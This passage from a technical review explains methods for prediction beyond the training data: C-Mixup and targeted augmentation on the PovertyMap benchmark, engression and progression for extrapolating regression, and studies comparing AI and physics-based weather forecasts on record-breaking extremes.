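The strength of the baseline matters for PovertyMap too. *C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.50 for plain training, while the WILDS researchers report 0.45. *C-Mixup* describes a larger network, ResNet-50, which may explain the difference, but it copies most of the other methods' scores from the earlier results. The 0.05 gap between the two plain-training scores is about as large as the gains reported for new methods.

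### Blending villages of similar wealth

Yao and colleagues' method, C-Mixup, builds on mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples. With a random λ between 0 and 1, the blended input is λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and the blended outcome is λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂. This can work badly for regression. If the task is to predict how far an object has turned, an equal blend of photographs taken at 0° and 180° is labelled 90°, but it doesn't look like a photograph taken at 90°.

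C-Mixup therefore mostly blends examples with similar outcomes. It chooses a partner j for example i with probability proportional to

exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / (2σ²))

where σ sets how similar the outcomes must be. Take a village with wealth 0.5, possible partners with 0.6, 1.0 and 2.5, and σ = 0.5. The probabilities are 62%, 38% and 0.02%.

The method blends pairs of villages with similar wealth, often from different countries, and doesn't need country labels. Blending a village on red soil with an equally rich one on dark soil leaves the wealth label unchanged and weakens the link between soil color and wealth in the training data. Yao and colleagues prove that this helps a linear model under covariate shift in irrelevant features. The proof doesn't cover cases where the same type of roof indicates different levels of wealth in different countries.

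On PovertyMap, C-Mixup scored 0.53, compared with 0.50 for plain training and 0.46 for ordinary mixup. Scores varied by about 0.07 depending on how the countries were split, so this result alone is weak evidence for C-Mixup. But C-Mixup beat plain training on the other out-of-distribution tests too. For example, it reduced the error in the worst state from 0.173 to 0.146 when predicting violent crime in US states missing from the training data.

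Gao and colleagues propose targeted augmentation, which requires more knowledge of the subject because the researcher must decide which differences between groups are irrelevant and randomise only those. To identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, they pasted each animal onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species. This changes the details of the scene but roughly keeps the habitat, which helps identify the species.

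| Task | Best earlier score | With targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospitals | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Bird species from recordings, new microphones | 31.8% | 37.8% |

The large gain in tumour classification came from varying the colour of the tissue stain, which differs between hospitals for reasons unrelated to cancer. Gao and colleagues tested three tasks, all of them classification, and did not try PovertyMap. Features unrelated to wealth would be harder to identify in an African landscape.

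### Wealth maps and group shift in 2025 and 2026

The best PovertyMap score in these comparisons comes from a model that also uses the location of each image. Crasto and Rolf use GeoCLIP, a network pretrained on geotagged Flickr photographs, to turn latitude and longitude into numbers that determine a multiplier and an offset for each image feature. The same kind of roof can therefore affect the prediction differently in different places. The model scored 0.57, while the best score on the official leaderboard was 0.53 when they checked it in November 2025.

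Location helps because nearby villages tend to be similarly wealthy. But for a country far from all the training countries, the location would be an unfamiliar input.

The standard model still loses accuracy on countries missing from its training data. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained it on one split of the countries and reported an r over all places of 0.868 on countries in the training data and 0.830 on ten unseen countries. This drop of about 0.04 matches the one in the original results.

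Larger models can rank places in unseen countries well by wealth. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, pretrained a network called Tempov on three million pairs of Landsat images, each pair showing one place in two seasons. They then trained it on survey data from 34 African countries. They report both the squared correlation r² and R². Errors that shift or stretch all the predictions together lower R² but not r². If three villages have wealth 1, 2 and 3 and the model predicts 2, 3 and 4, r² is 1 but R² is −0.5.

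When Tempov was trained on all the countries, including the one being tested, r² was 0.68 and R² was 0.63. For countries left out of training, r² stayed above 0.65, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that absolute wealth levels are harder to transfer across borders. An aid agency could therefore use such a map to choose the poorest districts within a country, but should be more careful when comparing that country with its neighbours. The study doesn't score rural and urban places separately, so it doesn't show whether Tempov has solved the harder part of PovertyMap.

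Survey data from a small number of local places can make up for much of the missing data. In Malawi, Zheng and colleagues started from a model trained on the 2008 census and added data from 144 places in a 2016 survey. The model's estimates for 2018 were about as good as those of other pretrained models that had used the whole survey, which covered ten times as many places.

*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) adds intervals to the maps. It uses data from about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of wealth for each place. Like other quantile intervals, these don't necessarily widen in a country whose roofs look unlike those in the training data.

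Methods for regression under group shift have brought modest gains. Xu, Li and colleagues give a training example more weight when there are few others with similar wealth from the same country or from countries with similar wealth distributions. On their version of PovertyMap, this reduced the overall error from 0.504 to 0.486. For combinations of country and wealth level with no training examples, the average error fell from 0.744 to 0.720, but the error on the worst such combination stayed at about 2 for every method they tried. That is larger than the gap of 1.2 between average wealth in the richest and poorest countries.

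## Engression and prediction beyond the largest observed input

When a single input exceeds its largest training value, the scatter of the training outcomes can sometimes show how the function continues. Squared-error training discards this information because it estimates only the conditional mean. Shen and Meinshausen (2023; journal version 2025) proposed engression, a generative method that learns the whole distribution of outcomes for each input. They proved that, under one assumption about the noise, it also learns part of the function beyond the range of the training data.

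### Noise in the output and noise in the input

Most regression models assume that noise adds to the output:

Y = g(X) + η

Here g is the unknown function and η is the noise. Engression's extrapolation relies on noise that adds to the input instead:

Y = g(X + η)

Shen and Meinshausen call this pre-additive noise. It is plausible when the recorded input differs from the one that produced the outcome. For example, a fertiliser spreader set to a dose of 2 might deliver anything between 1 and 3.

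Suppose g(x) = x², the training inputs run from 1 to 2, and noise spread evenly between −1 and 1 is added to the input before g is applied. At x = 2, the noisy input runs from 1 to 3, so the outcomes run from 1 to 9. The largest outcome, 9, is g(3), although no recorded input exceeds 2. If the same noise were added to the output instead, the outcomes at x = 2 would run from 3 to 5, regardless of the values of g above 2.

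A network trained on squared error learns the average of (x + η)², which is x² + 1/3, and the data determine that average only up to x = 2.

The noise is not observed, so matching an outcome of 9 to an input of 3 requires comparing outcomes at different inputs. Since g is increasing and the median noise is 0, the median outcome at x is g(x). The highest outcome at x = 1 is 4, which is also the median outcome at x = 2, so the largest noise must be 1. The highest outcome at x = 2, which is 9, must therefore be g(3). The 75th percentile at x = 1.5 is also 4, so the 75th percentile of the noise is 0.5. The 75th percentile at x = 2, which is 6.25, is then g(2.5).

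### Training on the energy score

To use these percentiles, a model has to reproduce the full distribution of outcomes. An engression network takes random numbers as extra inputs, so each run gives a different prediction for the same x. If Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two such predictions, training minimises the average of

|Y − Ŷ| − ½ · |Ŷ − Ŷ′|

This is the negative of the energy score. The first term rewards predictions close to the outcome, and the second rewards predictions that differ from each other.

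The valve ends up shut (0) or fully open (100) with equal probability. A model that always predicts 50 has a loss of 50. A model that draws 0 or 100 at random also misses by 50 on average, but its loss is 50 − 25 = 25 because the loss subtracts half the average difference between two draws, which is 50. A model that draws −50 or 150 at random has too wide a spread, and its loss is 100 − 50 = 50. In general, the loss is lowest only when the model's distribution matches the true one.

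In their experiments, Shen and Meinshausen drew two predictions per training example at each step of gradient descent. To predict, the user runs the trained network many times on one input, with new random numbers each time. The average of the outputs estimates the conditional mean, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Let x_max be the largest training input and η_max the largest noise. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers g exactly up to x_max + η_max, along with the distribution of the noise. The theorem assumes that:

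- the noise is symmetric around zero and independent of the input;
- the training inputs cover every value below x_max;
- g is strictly monotone, smooth and not a straight line;
- the noise really enters at the input.

In the example, g is known up to 3. More noise extends this range, and unbounded noise, such as normal noise, extends it to every x. But any real sample has a largest noise value, so the bounded version is more realistic.

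Monotonicity matters because the argument matches percentiles of the outcome with percentiles of the noise. If the training inputs included 0, an outcome of 1 there could come from noise of +1 or −1, and the data at that input would not show which side of the curve the outcome came from. The function only has to be monotone within η_max of the edge of the data, on either side.

If g is known only up to 3, the median can be predicted for x up to 3, but the 97.5th percentile only for x up to 2.05, because it depends on g at x + 0.95.

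| Prediction | Noise at that percentile | Data determine it up to |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5th percentile | −0.95 | x = 3.95 |
| Median | 0 | x = 3 |
| 97.5th percentile | 0.95 | x = 2.05 |

The upper end of a 95% interval therefore has almost no guarantee beyond the data. The mean depends on all the percentiles, so it is never determined exactly beyond x = 2, but its error can stay small. If g rises by at most 10 per unit of x, then by Shen and Meinshausen's formula, the predicted means of two engression models that fit the training data perfectly can differ by at most 0.6 at x = 2.5 and 2.5 at x = 3. For squared-error regression, the limits are 5 and 10.

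These results assume unlimited data. For a quadratic function with only two distinct training inputs, Shen and Meinshausen also prove an error bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data.

### When the noise enters at the output

Under the input-noise model, the spread of the outcomes depends on the slope of g. In the example, the outcomes span 4 units at x = 1 and 8 units at x = 2. If the data have output noise instead, the spread is the same at every input, and the input-noise model can reproduce that only with a constant slope, so it fits a straight line.

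Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression approaches a straight line when trained on a quadratic function observed at two inputs. For example, if x² is observed at 1 and 2 with output noise, engression approaches 3x − 2, which predicts 7 at x = 3, where the true value is 9, and 10 at x = 4, where it is 16. Both predictions are too low, but a quadratic fitted by least squares to the same data could give any value at x = 3 or x = 4. The proof doesn't cover curved functions observed at many inputs, where a straight line would not fit the training data.

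The spread is also a partial test of the assumption. A constant spread around a curved median rules out pure input noise. A spread that grows with the slope is evidence for input noise, but it isn't proof. Output noise that varies with x in just the right way would give identical outcomes at every training input, while g stayed flat from 2 onwards. The 9 recorded at x = 2 would then be a very noisy 4. No training data can exclude this possibility, so the extrapolation depends on a belief about how the noise arises. (If g is a straight line, the two models coincide and the question doesn't matter.)

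Both kinds of noise can occur together. For quadratic functions, Shen and Meinshausen prove that they can still be distinguished from the data if both are symmetric and unbounded. This is because output noise adds the same variance at every input, while the variance from input noise changes with the slope. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses a model with both kinds of noise.

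### Simulations and 590 real-data tests

The simulations used four increasing functions, with training inputs up to 2 and normal noise that rarely exceeded 2. Engression's median predictions stayed close to the truth up to about x = 4, in line with the theorem, and then drifted away. Identical networks trained on squared or absolute error fitted equally well up to 2 and failed soon after. Each simulation had 50,000 or 100,000 training examples for a single input variable, far more than most of the engineering datasets contain.

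In the real-data tests, Shen and Meinshausen took pairs of variables from six datasets, including climate simulations, a US health survey, gene expression and the Italian air-quality data. They cut each dataset at one of five points along the input, trained on one side, and chose the networks' settings by cross-validation on that side. This gave 590 tests, all with test inputs entirely outside the training range. The table shows how often each method's squared error was much larger than that of the best method in the same test.

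| Error exceeds the best by more than | Engression | Network, absolute error | Network, squared error | Linear regression | Linear quantile regression | Quantile forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 44% | 56% | 54% | 61% | 83% |
| 30% | 12% | 22% | 41% | 34% | 38% | 62% |
| 100% | 3% | 9% | 25% | 11% | 13% | 28% |

Engression was rarely far from the best. Linear regression beat the squared-error network on this measure, which suggests that many of these relations were nearly straight beyond the cut. Some of engression's success may therefore come from extrapolating along a straight line rather than from using the noise to learn the curve. The tests also included nearly every pair in both directions, and the input-noise assumption must fail in at least one direction unless the relation is linear.

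Six further tests used several inputs, a case the extrapolation theorem doesn't cover. In all six, the squared-error network had the lowest training error and the highest test error. Its test errors were between 0.68 and 3.81, compared with 0.17 to 0.64 for engression and 0.25 to 1.47 for linear regression.

On three datasets, engression's 95% intervals contained 89 to 92% of the outcomes beyond the training range. The intervals from linear methods contained 26 to 37%, and those from quantile forests contained 15 to 69%. Engression's coverage was much better than the theory guarantees for the upper end of an interval, so it may not carry over to data that curve more sharply.

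### Matching rare inputs with rare outcomes

Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, make an assumption about extreme values instead of the position of the noise. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace each input and each outcome by a number that depends only on how rare it is. In the upper half of the data, a value that is exceeded with probability p becomes −ln(2p).
2. Fit a straight line to the median outcome on this scale, using mainly the most extreme inputs.
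3. For a new input, estimate its rarity from a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for the tail of a distribution, and read the rarity of the outcome from the line.
4. Convert that rarity back into an outcome, using the fitted tail of the outcomes.

Without noise, if g is increasing, the line is the same for every g, because an input that one case in 10,000 exceeds goes with an outcome that one case in 10,000 exceeds. The method therefore doesn't need the formula for g. Suppose that an input exceeds x with probability 1/x² and that the outcome is the square of the input. The outcome then exceeds y with probability 1/y. Among 1,000 examples, the largest input is about 32 and the largest outcome about 1,000. A new input of 100 is exceeded with probability 1/10,000, and the outcome exceeded with that probability is 10,000, which is 100².

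Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error of the predicted median goes to zero towards the edge of the distribution, within limits that depend on the tails. The result covers many cases of both output noise and input noise, as long as the noise does not have a heavier tail than g(X). It requires inputs with no fixed upper limit, so the method has no guarantee for a building with 40% glazing if the training data were cut off at 25%.

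Their simulations also test engression independently, and with noise added to the output, which violates its assumption. They drew 1,000 training examples from each of three curved functions and tested predictions at inputs that fewer than one training draw in 10,000 would reach. Engression and progression did about equally well, and both beat a random forest, whose predictions stayed flat. Engression's predictions were too shallow for the cubic, and progression's were too steep for the quadratic. Progression was best under every shift when there were two inputs with additive effects. Engression was best when there were five interacting inputs and the average of one shifted.

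### Bounds from derivatives

Pfister and Bühlmann make no assumption about the noise. The used-car example applied the simplest version of their bounds, which assumes that the slope outside the data stays within the range of slopes inside. If the function x² is known only for x between 1 and 2, its slopes there run from 2 to 4. The bounds at x = 3 are then 6 and 8, but the true value is 9.

Their method also works with higher derivatives. The second-order version assumes that the curvature, not the slope, stays within its observed range. Taylor's theorem then gives, from the edge of the data,

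g(3) = g(2) + g′(2) · 1 + ½ · g″ · 1² = 4 + 4 + 1 = 9

The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so the upper and lower bounds coincide at the correct value. The first-order version would have given a narrow range with no sign that it was wrong. The training data cannot show which order is right outside their range, and second derivatives are harder to estimate from noisy data than slopes. Bounds have the advantage of widening where the data leave more room for disagreement, whereas engression and progression each return a single curve.

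### Later work

The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) argues that assuming a fixed, bounded training range may be too restrictive, because flexible models already struggle inside the support where data are sparse. *Extrapolation of extreme covariates in generalized additive regression using extreme-value theory* (Carcaiso, Engelke et al., 2026) extends the extreme-value approach to models that add up the effects of several inputs.

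Recent theory for engression with deep networks mostly does not address extrapolation. *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression* (2026) proves how fast the network's loss, averaged over the training distribution, approaches the best possible loss as the amount of data grows. *ANGLE* (2026), a version of engression for outcomes that are angles, assumes that the functions are analytic, so their values on any interval determine them everywhere. This is a strong assumption, and tiny errors inside the interval can still become large outside it.

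Monotonicity is the condition most likely to fail in practice. According to *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026), real data that vary over space and time violate it. The paper's forecasting method still adds noise to the input, because passing noise through a nonlinear function can produce more varied distributions.

Some researchers have borrowed engression's noise without the rest of the method. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes a climate model with neural-network components, whose developers added random noise to the networks' inputs during training. They raised the noise after each pass through the data unless the fit had worsened by more than a set tolerance. This may make the networks smoother and more stable, but it can't reveal the function beyond the data. In engression, the noise is informative because it affected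 the recorded outcomes. If the recorded pair is x = 2 and y = 4, adding noise to train on an input of 2.7 with the same outcome gives no information about g(2.7).

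## Record-breaking weather in single forecasts and generative ensembles

Like engression, some AI weather models learn a distribution of outcomes, while others return a single forecast close to the average. This difference was central to a 2026 dispute over record-breaking weather.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models that return a single forecast. They used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, the training period of nearly all these models, to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind at every land point outside Antarctica in each calendar month. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record. Counting each grid point and time separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. They also ran the test on 2018.

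Across all weather in 2020, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately at most lead times than HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Those two models and a third, Pangu-Weather, also forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days.

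The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES was about as accurate on large cold records as on small ones, and underestimated large heat and wind records only mildly. The AI models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if their predictions had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme training value. They expected generative models to have similar problems because they learn from the same ERA5 data.

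### Why a forecast of the average falls short on records

Models such as GraphCast train on squared error or a similar loss, so they approximate the conditional mean. Suppose that, given today's atmosphere, next week's temperature in a town is normally distributed with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and the local record is 40°C. The ideal single forecast under squared error is 38°C. If we judge that forecast only on cases when the temperature turns out to be extreme, it looks bad.

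| Cases kept | Share of all cases | Average temperature in these cases | Shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 (any record) | 2.3% | 40.4 | 2.4 |
| Above 41 | 0.13% | 41.3 | 3.3 |
| Above 42 | 0.003% | 42.2 | 4.2 |

The error grows almost linearly with the margin, even though the forecast has no cap and makes the best use of the available information. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues prove more generally that an ideal mean forecast is too low on average for outcomes above any threshold, and that raising the threshold can't reduce the shortfall. They add that real error curves need not rise this steadily, because they pool many places and weather situations.

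In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can reward bad forecasts. In their simulation, a forecaster who knew the true average for each case had a mean squared error of 0.67, and one who always added 2.5 to that average had an error of 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the exaggerated forecasts had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

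Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in three ways. First, they found that errors across all weather were of similar size for every model, which suggests that HRES's advantage didn't come from exaggerated forecasts. Second, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down and calculated precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast). HRES had higher precision than the AI models at the same recall. Third, they looked only at cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, so that the selection didn't depend on the outcome. HRES was again more accurate.

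The selection effect explains why the AI errors grow with the margin, but it doesn't by itself explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so its forecast is one possible future, not an average. If it were a random draw from the distribution in the example, it would also average 38 in the cases that ended above 40, and its mean squared error there would exceed the mean forecast's by the variance, which is 1. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on records, such as finer resolution, better information about those cases or a closer match to the data used as the truth.

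### Two versions of the truth

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 (the state from which each HRES forecast starts) are different estimates of the true temperature at each grid point. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0. As a check, they also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES still performed better.

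Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and changed only the reference data. The table shows the root mean squared error of two-day forecasts for the same records, those that appear in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
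| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

All three AI models beat HRES on both heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but lost to it when scored against HRES-fc0. The ranking for temperature therefore depends mostly on which dataset a model resembles. This undermines the claim that AI models generally fail on temperature records, but HRES beat them on wind records under both references.

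Averaging may explain part of the wind result. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 m/s from the west or from the south, the average of the two wind vectors has a speed of about 14 m/s. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that GraphCast's wind speeds are much too low on average for this reason.

FuXi also forecast fewer records at longer lead times. It forecast 4,616 heat records and 1,096 wind records two days ahead, but only 1,158 and 38 ten days ahead, while ERA5 contains 7,754 and 2,676. This decline points to averaging, as FuXi's Dubai forecasts did, because a cap set by the training data should apply equally at every lead time. However, Pangu-Weather's counts changed much less.

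*Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts from 10 to 15 days ahead. FuXi had the smallest average temperature error of the six AI models tested, but its maps lost detail abruptly between day 10 and day 11, when a separate network for longer lead times takes over. FuXi's error was 30% larger in heatwaves than overall. The European centre's physics-based model caught a larger share of extreme heat than any of the AI models.

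### Diffusion and flow matching

A generative weather model can produce sharp forecasts by sampling one possible future at a time. GenCast does this with a diffusion model. Training adds random noise to a real outcome, and the network learns to recover the original by minimizing squared error. The best prediction is again a conditional mean, but the inputs now include the noisy value, which gives partial information about which outcome occurred.

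The valve from earlier is equally likely to end up shut (0) or fully open (100). If the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000, a noisy value of 300 gives almost no information about the valve's final position, and the best guess is 51. With a standard deviation of 30, a noisy value of 80 almost certainly came from an open valve, and the best guess is 97.

To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise, moves part of the way towards the network's best guess, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels. Random differences in the starting noise determine whether the value ends near 0 or near 100, and it rarely ends near 50.

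GenCast does this for the whole globe at once. It also takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere as inputs, and it outputs the change in the weather over 12 hours. Thirty such steps, each with new noise, give a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process gives an ensemble. Price and colleagues found that individual forecasts stayed sharp even 15 days ahead, while the average of 50 of them was blurry, like GraphCast's forecast.

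Flow matching also turns noise into outcomes. During training, a straight line connects a random starting value to a real outcome, and the network learns the speed along it. If the line runs from 20 to 100 in one unit of time, the halfway point is 60 and the speed is 80. Many lines can pass through 60 at the same moment, so the network learns their average speed. To make a forecast, the model starts from a new random value and follows the predicted speeds in small steps.

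The French model ArchesWeatherGen combines this method with ordinary regression. A network trained on squared error first predicts the next state of the atmosphere, and a flow-matching network then samples the difference between that prediction and the real state (*AIMIP Phase 1*, 2026). Changing the noise gives another forecast, so one trained model can produce an ensemble of any size (*Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations*, 2026).

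### The CRPS and its record-weighted form

A third way to build an ensemble is to train on a score for whole distributions. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares a forecast distribution with the single outcome x that occurred:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[x ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most z, and 1[x ≤ z] is 1 if the observed temperature x was at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the forecast distribution is the true one. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error.

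If an ensemble's four forecasts are 38, 39, 40 and 41°C and the temperature reaches 41°C, F is 0.25 between 38 and 39, 0.5 between 39 and 40, and 0.75 between 40 and 41, while the indicator is 0 throughout. The CRPS is 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.75² ≈ 0.88°C.

The record-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral beyond the record. If the record is 40, that part is 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The table compares the ensemble with a single forecast of its average, 39.5.

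| Forecast | CRPS if 41 occurs | Part above the record | CRPS if 38 occurs | Part above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 38, 39, 40 and 41 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Single forecast of 39.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The record-weighted score counts every day, including days without a record, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma. An ensemble gets a small penalty whenever it gives some chance to a record that doesn't happen.

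The CRPS, which engression also minimises, is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome minus half the average distance between two forecasts. In a small ensemble, the average distance between forecasts is too low because it includes each forecast's zero distance from itself. A "fair" version leaves those pairs out, but as a training loss it can fail to penalise a bad forecast. If one of two forecasts is exactly right and the other is 40 degrees off, the fair score is 40/2 − 40/2 = 0, the same as for two perfect forecasts. The European centre's *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) therefore uses an "almost fair" version.

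Google DeepMind also trained WeatherNext 2 on the CRPS, and the model produces different forecasts through random changes to its network. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced the method, reports a better CRPS than GenCast's on 99.9% of the targets tested, with an average improvement of 6.5%.

### Four AI ensembles on the records of 2022

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether generative ensembles do better on records. They compared ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast and U-Cast with IFS-ENS, the European centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. U-Cast trains on the CRPS and gets its ensemble partly from Monte Carlo dropout. They counted a land value in 2022 as a record if it was beyond the ERA5 extremes for 1979 to 2021, and they also used ERA5 as the ground truth for the forecasts.

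Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' record-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34% lower than that of IFS-ENS for heat records and 34 to 41% lower for cold records. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold. For wind, three of the ensembles did 16 to 19% better at two days, while the small GenCast did 29% worse.

Van Velthoven and colleagues then moved the threshold beyond the record, in steps based on the year-to-year standard deviation of each month's extreme. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the gains for heat reached 55 to 62%. This is weak evidence that the models extrapolate well, because only 28 of the 5,129 heat records were that extreme, and neighbouring points can belong to the same heatwave. IFS-ENS also forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so part of the gain comes from the poor performance of IFS-ENS.

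Much of the gain came from days without a record. For heat, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the record threshold came from assigning less probability to records that didn't occur, and its loss on actual records barely changed. For the other three ensembles, that share was 54 to 58%. Fewer false alarms help people who act on warnings, but they don't show that a model forecasts actual records better.

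Cold records provide better evidence of that. In the 203 cases at two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's average loss on the cold extremes that occurred was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for IFS-ENS.

The results also depended on the reference data. With HRES-fc0 as the truth, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and the small GenCast generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the heat-record threshold and better well beyond it. WeatherNext 2, the only one of the four models that its developers had fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, did better on ordinary temperatures under both references.

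### Heat records at weather stations

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, studied heat records in 2022 on a finer grid, using WeatherNext 2 and the full operational version of GenCast. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurs, 0 if not). A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if a record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't. For forecasts three days ahead, with HRES-fc0 as the truth, GenCast's score was 21% better than that of IFS-ENS, and WeatherNext 2's was 24% better.

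Weather services usually correct their ensembles statistically before issuing forecasts, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected IFS-ENS. It was 14% better than the raw version but still worse than both AI models. The correction also fixed a serious weakness of the raw ensemble, in which every forecast was too low for many of the records. Depending on the lead time, this happened for 39 to 45% of the records in the raw ensemble, 9 to 16% after correction and 9 to 21% for the AI models.

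On 19 July 2022, when London broke its temperature record, the observed temperature was above every raw IFS-ENS forecast issued 36 and 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. In Brussels, the AI models' longer-range forecasts were too hot.

With ERA5 as the ground truth, the results were mixed, and IFS-ENS had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. The two datasets share only 317,268 heat records on this grid, out of 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0.

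Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than IFS-ENS on station records and GenCast was 7% better. Three and a half days ahead, when most of the land surface is in daylight, the gains were 19% and 16%. These results are the best evidence that the AI advantage on heat does not come only from a match between a model and its reference data, although both reference datasets also include station measurements. Still, 50 to 52% of station records lay above every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for IFS-ENS. Each station's forecast came from a grid square, which can smooth out local peaks.

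### How much a single forecast can reveal about extremes

A forecast that is always too low on hot days can still be useful if its highest values come before the hottest days. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of usefulness by converting single forecasts into probabilities, based on the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. They required that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution of outcomes.

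Suppose a model never forecasts more than 36°C. It forecasts 36°C on ten days, and the temperature passes 40°C on three of those days and on no others. The converted forecast for those ten days still gives a 30% chance of passing 40°C.

After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on the monthly records of 2020 for pressure, temperature, wind and rain at every lead time tested, from one to ten days. This suggests the model's single forecasts contained good information about records, but their values spanned too narrow a range.

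The scores measure potential skill, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same 2020 outcomes that they used for scoring. If the conversion were fitted only to earlier years, the forecast distribution couldn't go beyond the highest temperature in those years. It would give every new record a probability of zero, and every model would get the same score. A forecaster would need another assumption about the tail of the distribution to use the models' information about records.

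Biegert and colleagues also describe a parallel study of 2022 records, co-authored by Zhang, in which every model started from the same data and was scored against the same data. HRES did best when they scored only the records that occurred, as Zhang and colleagues had done in their main test. With the converted forecasts, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently better than the AI models. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and HRES by raising false alarms. The rankings changed mainly because of systematic errors that a correction can remove, and less because of differences in how well the models separated extreme days from ordinary ones.

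### Generative training and other differences between the models

None of these studies isolates the effect of generative training, because the models also differ in resolution, architecture, starting data and training period. WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, and the small GenCast on data up to 2018. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared these models with a physics-based ensemble, so an advantage could come from any difference between an AI model and a physical one.

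Price and colleagues came closer by running GraphCast from slightly different starting states to make an ensemble. GenCast had a better CRPS than this ensemble on 99.6% of the targets, and the ensemble was consistently overconfident. But the test covered weather in general, and GenCast and GraphCast are different networks. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same years, once on squared error and once generatively, and score both on records. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen are almost such a pair, but Van Velthoven and colleagues tested only the generative one.

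Generative training does not make up for gaps in the training data either, because the CRPS, like squared error, is an average over the training examples. These weather models also do not make the assumptions behind engression's guarantee outside that data.

### Local records and a global model

Zhang and colleagues treated a case as out of distribution if a variable fell outside its past range for that place and month. But a global network learns from all places and seasons, so it may forecast a local record using what it learned from similar weather elsewhere, as with the rain in Dubai. For example, 40°C was a record in London in July 2022 but is common in Delhi in May.

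Local records are also common. Even in an unchanging climate, the hottest moment of 40 Julys at one place is equally likely to fall in any of the 40 years. A single test year would therefore break the record of the previous 39 in about 73,000 of the 2.9 million combinations of grid point and month, or 1 in 40. Conversely, the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record, if it combines familiar values of temperature, wind and humidity in a new way.

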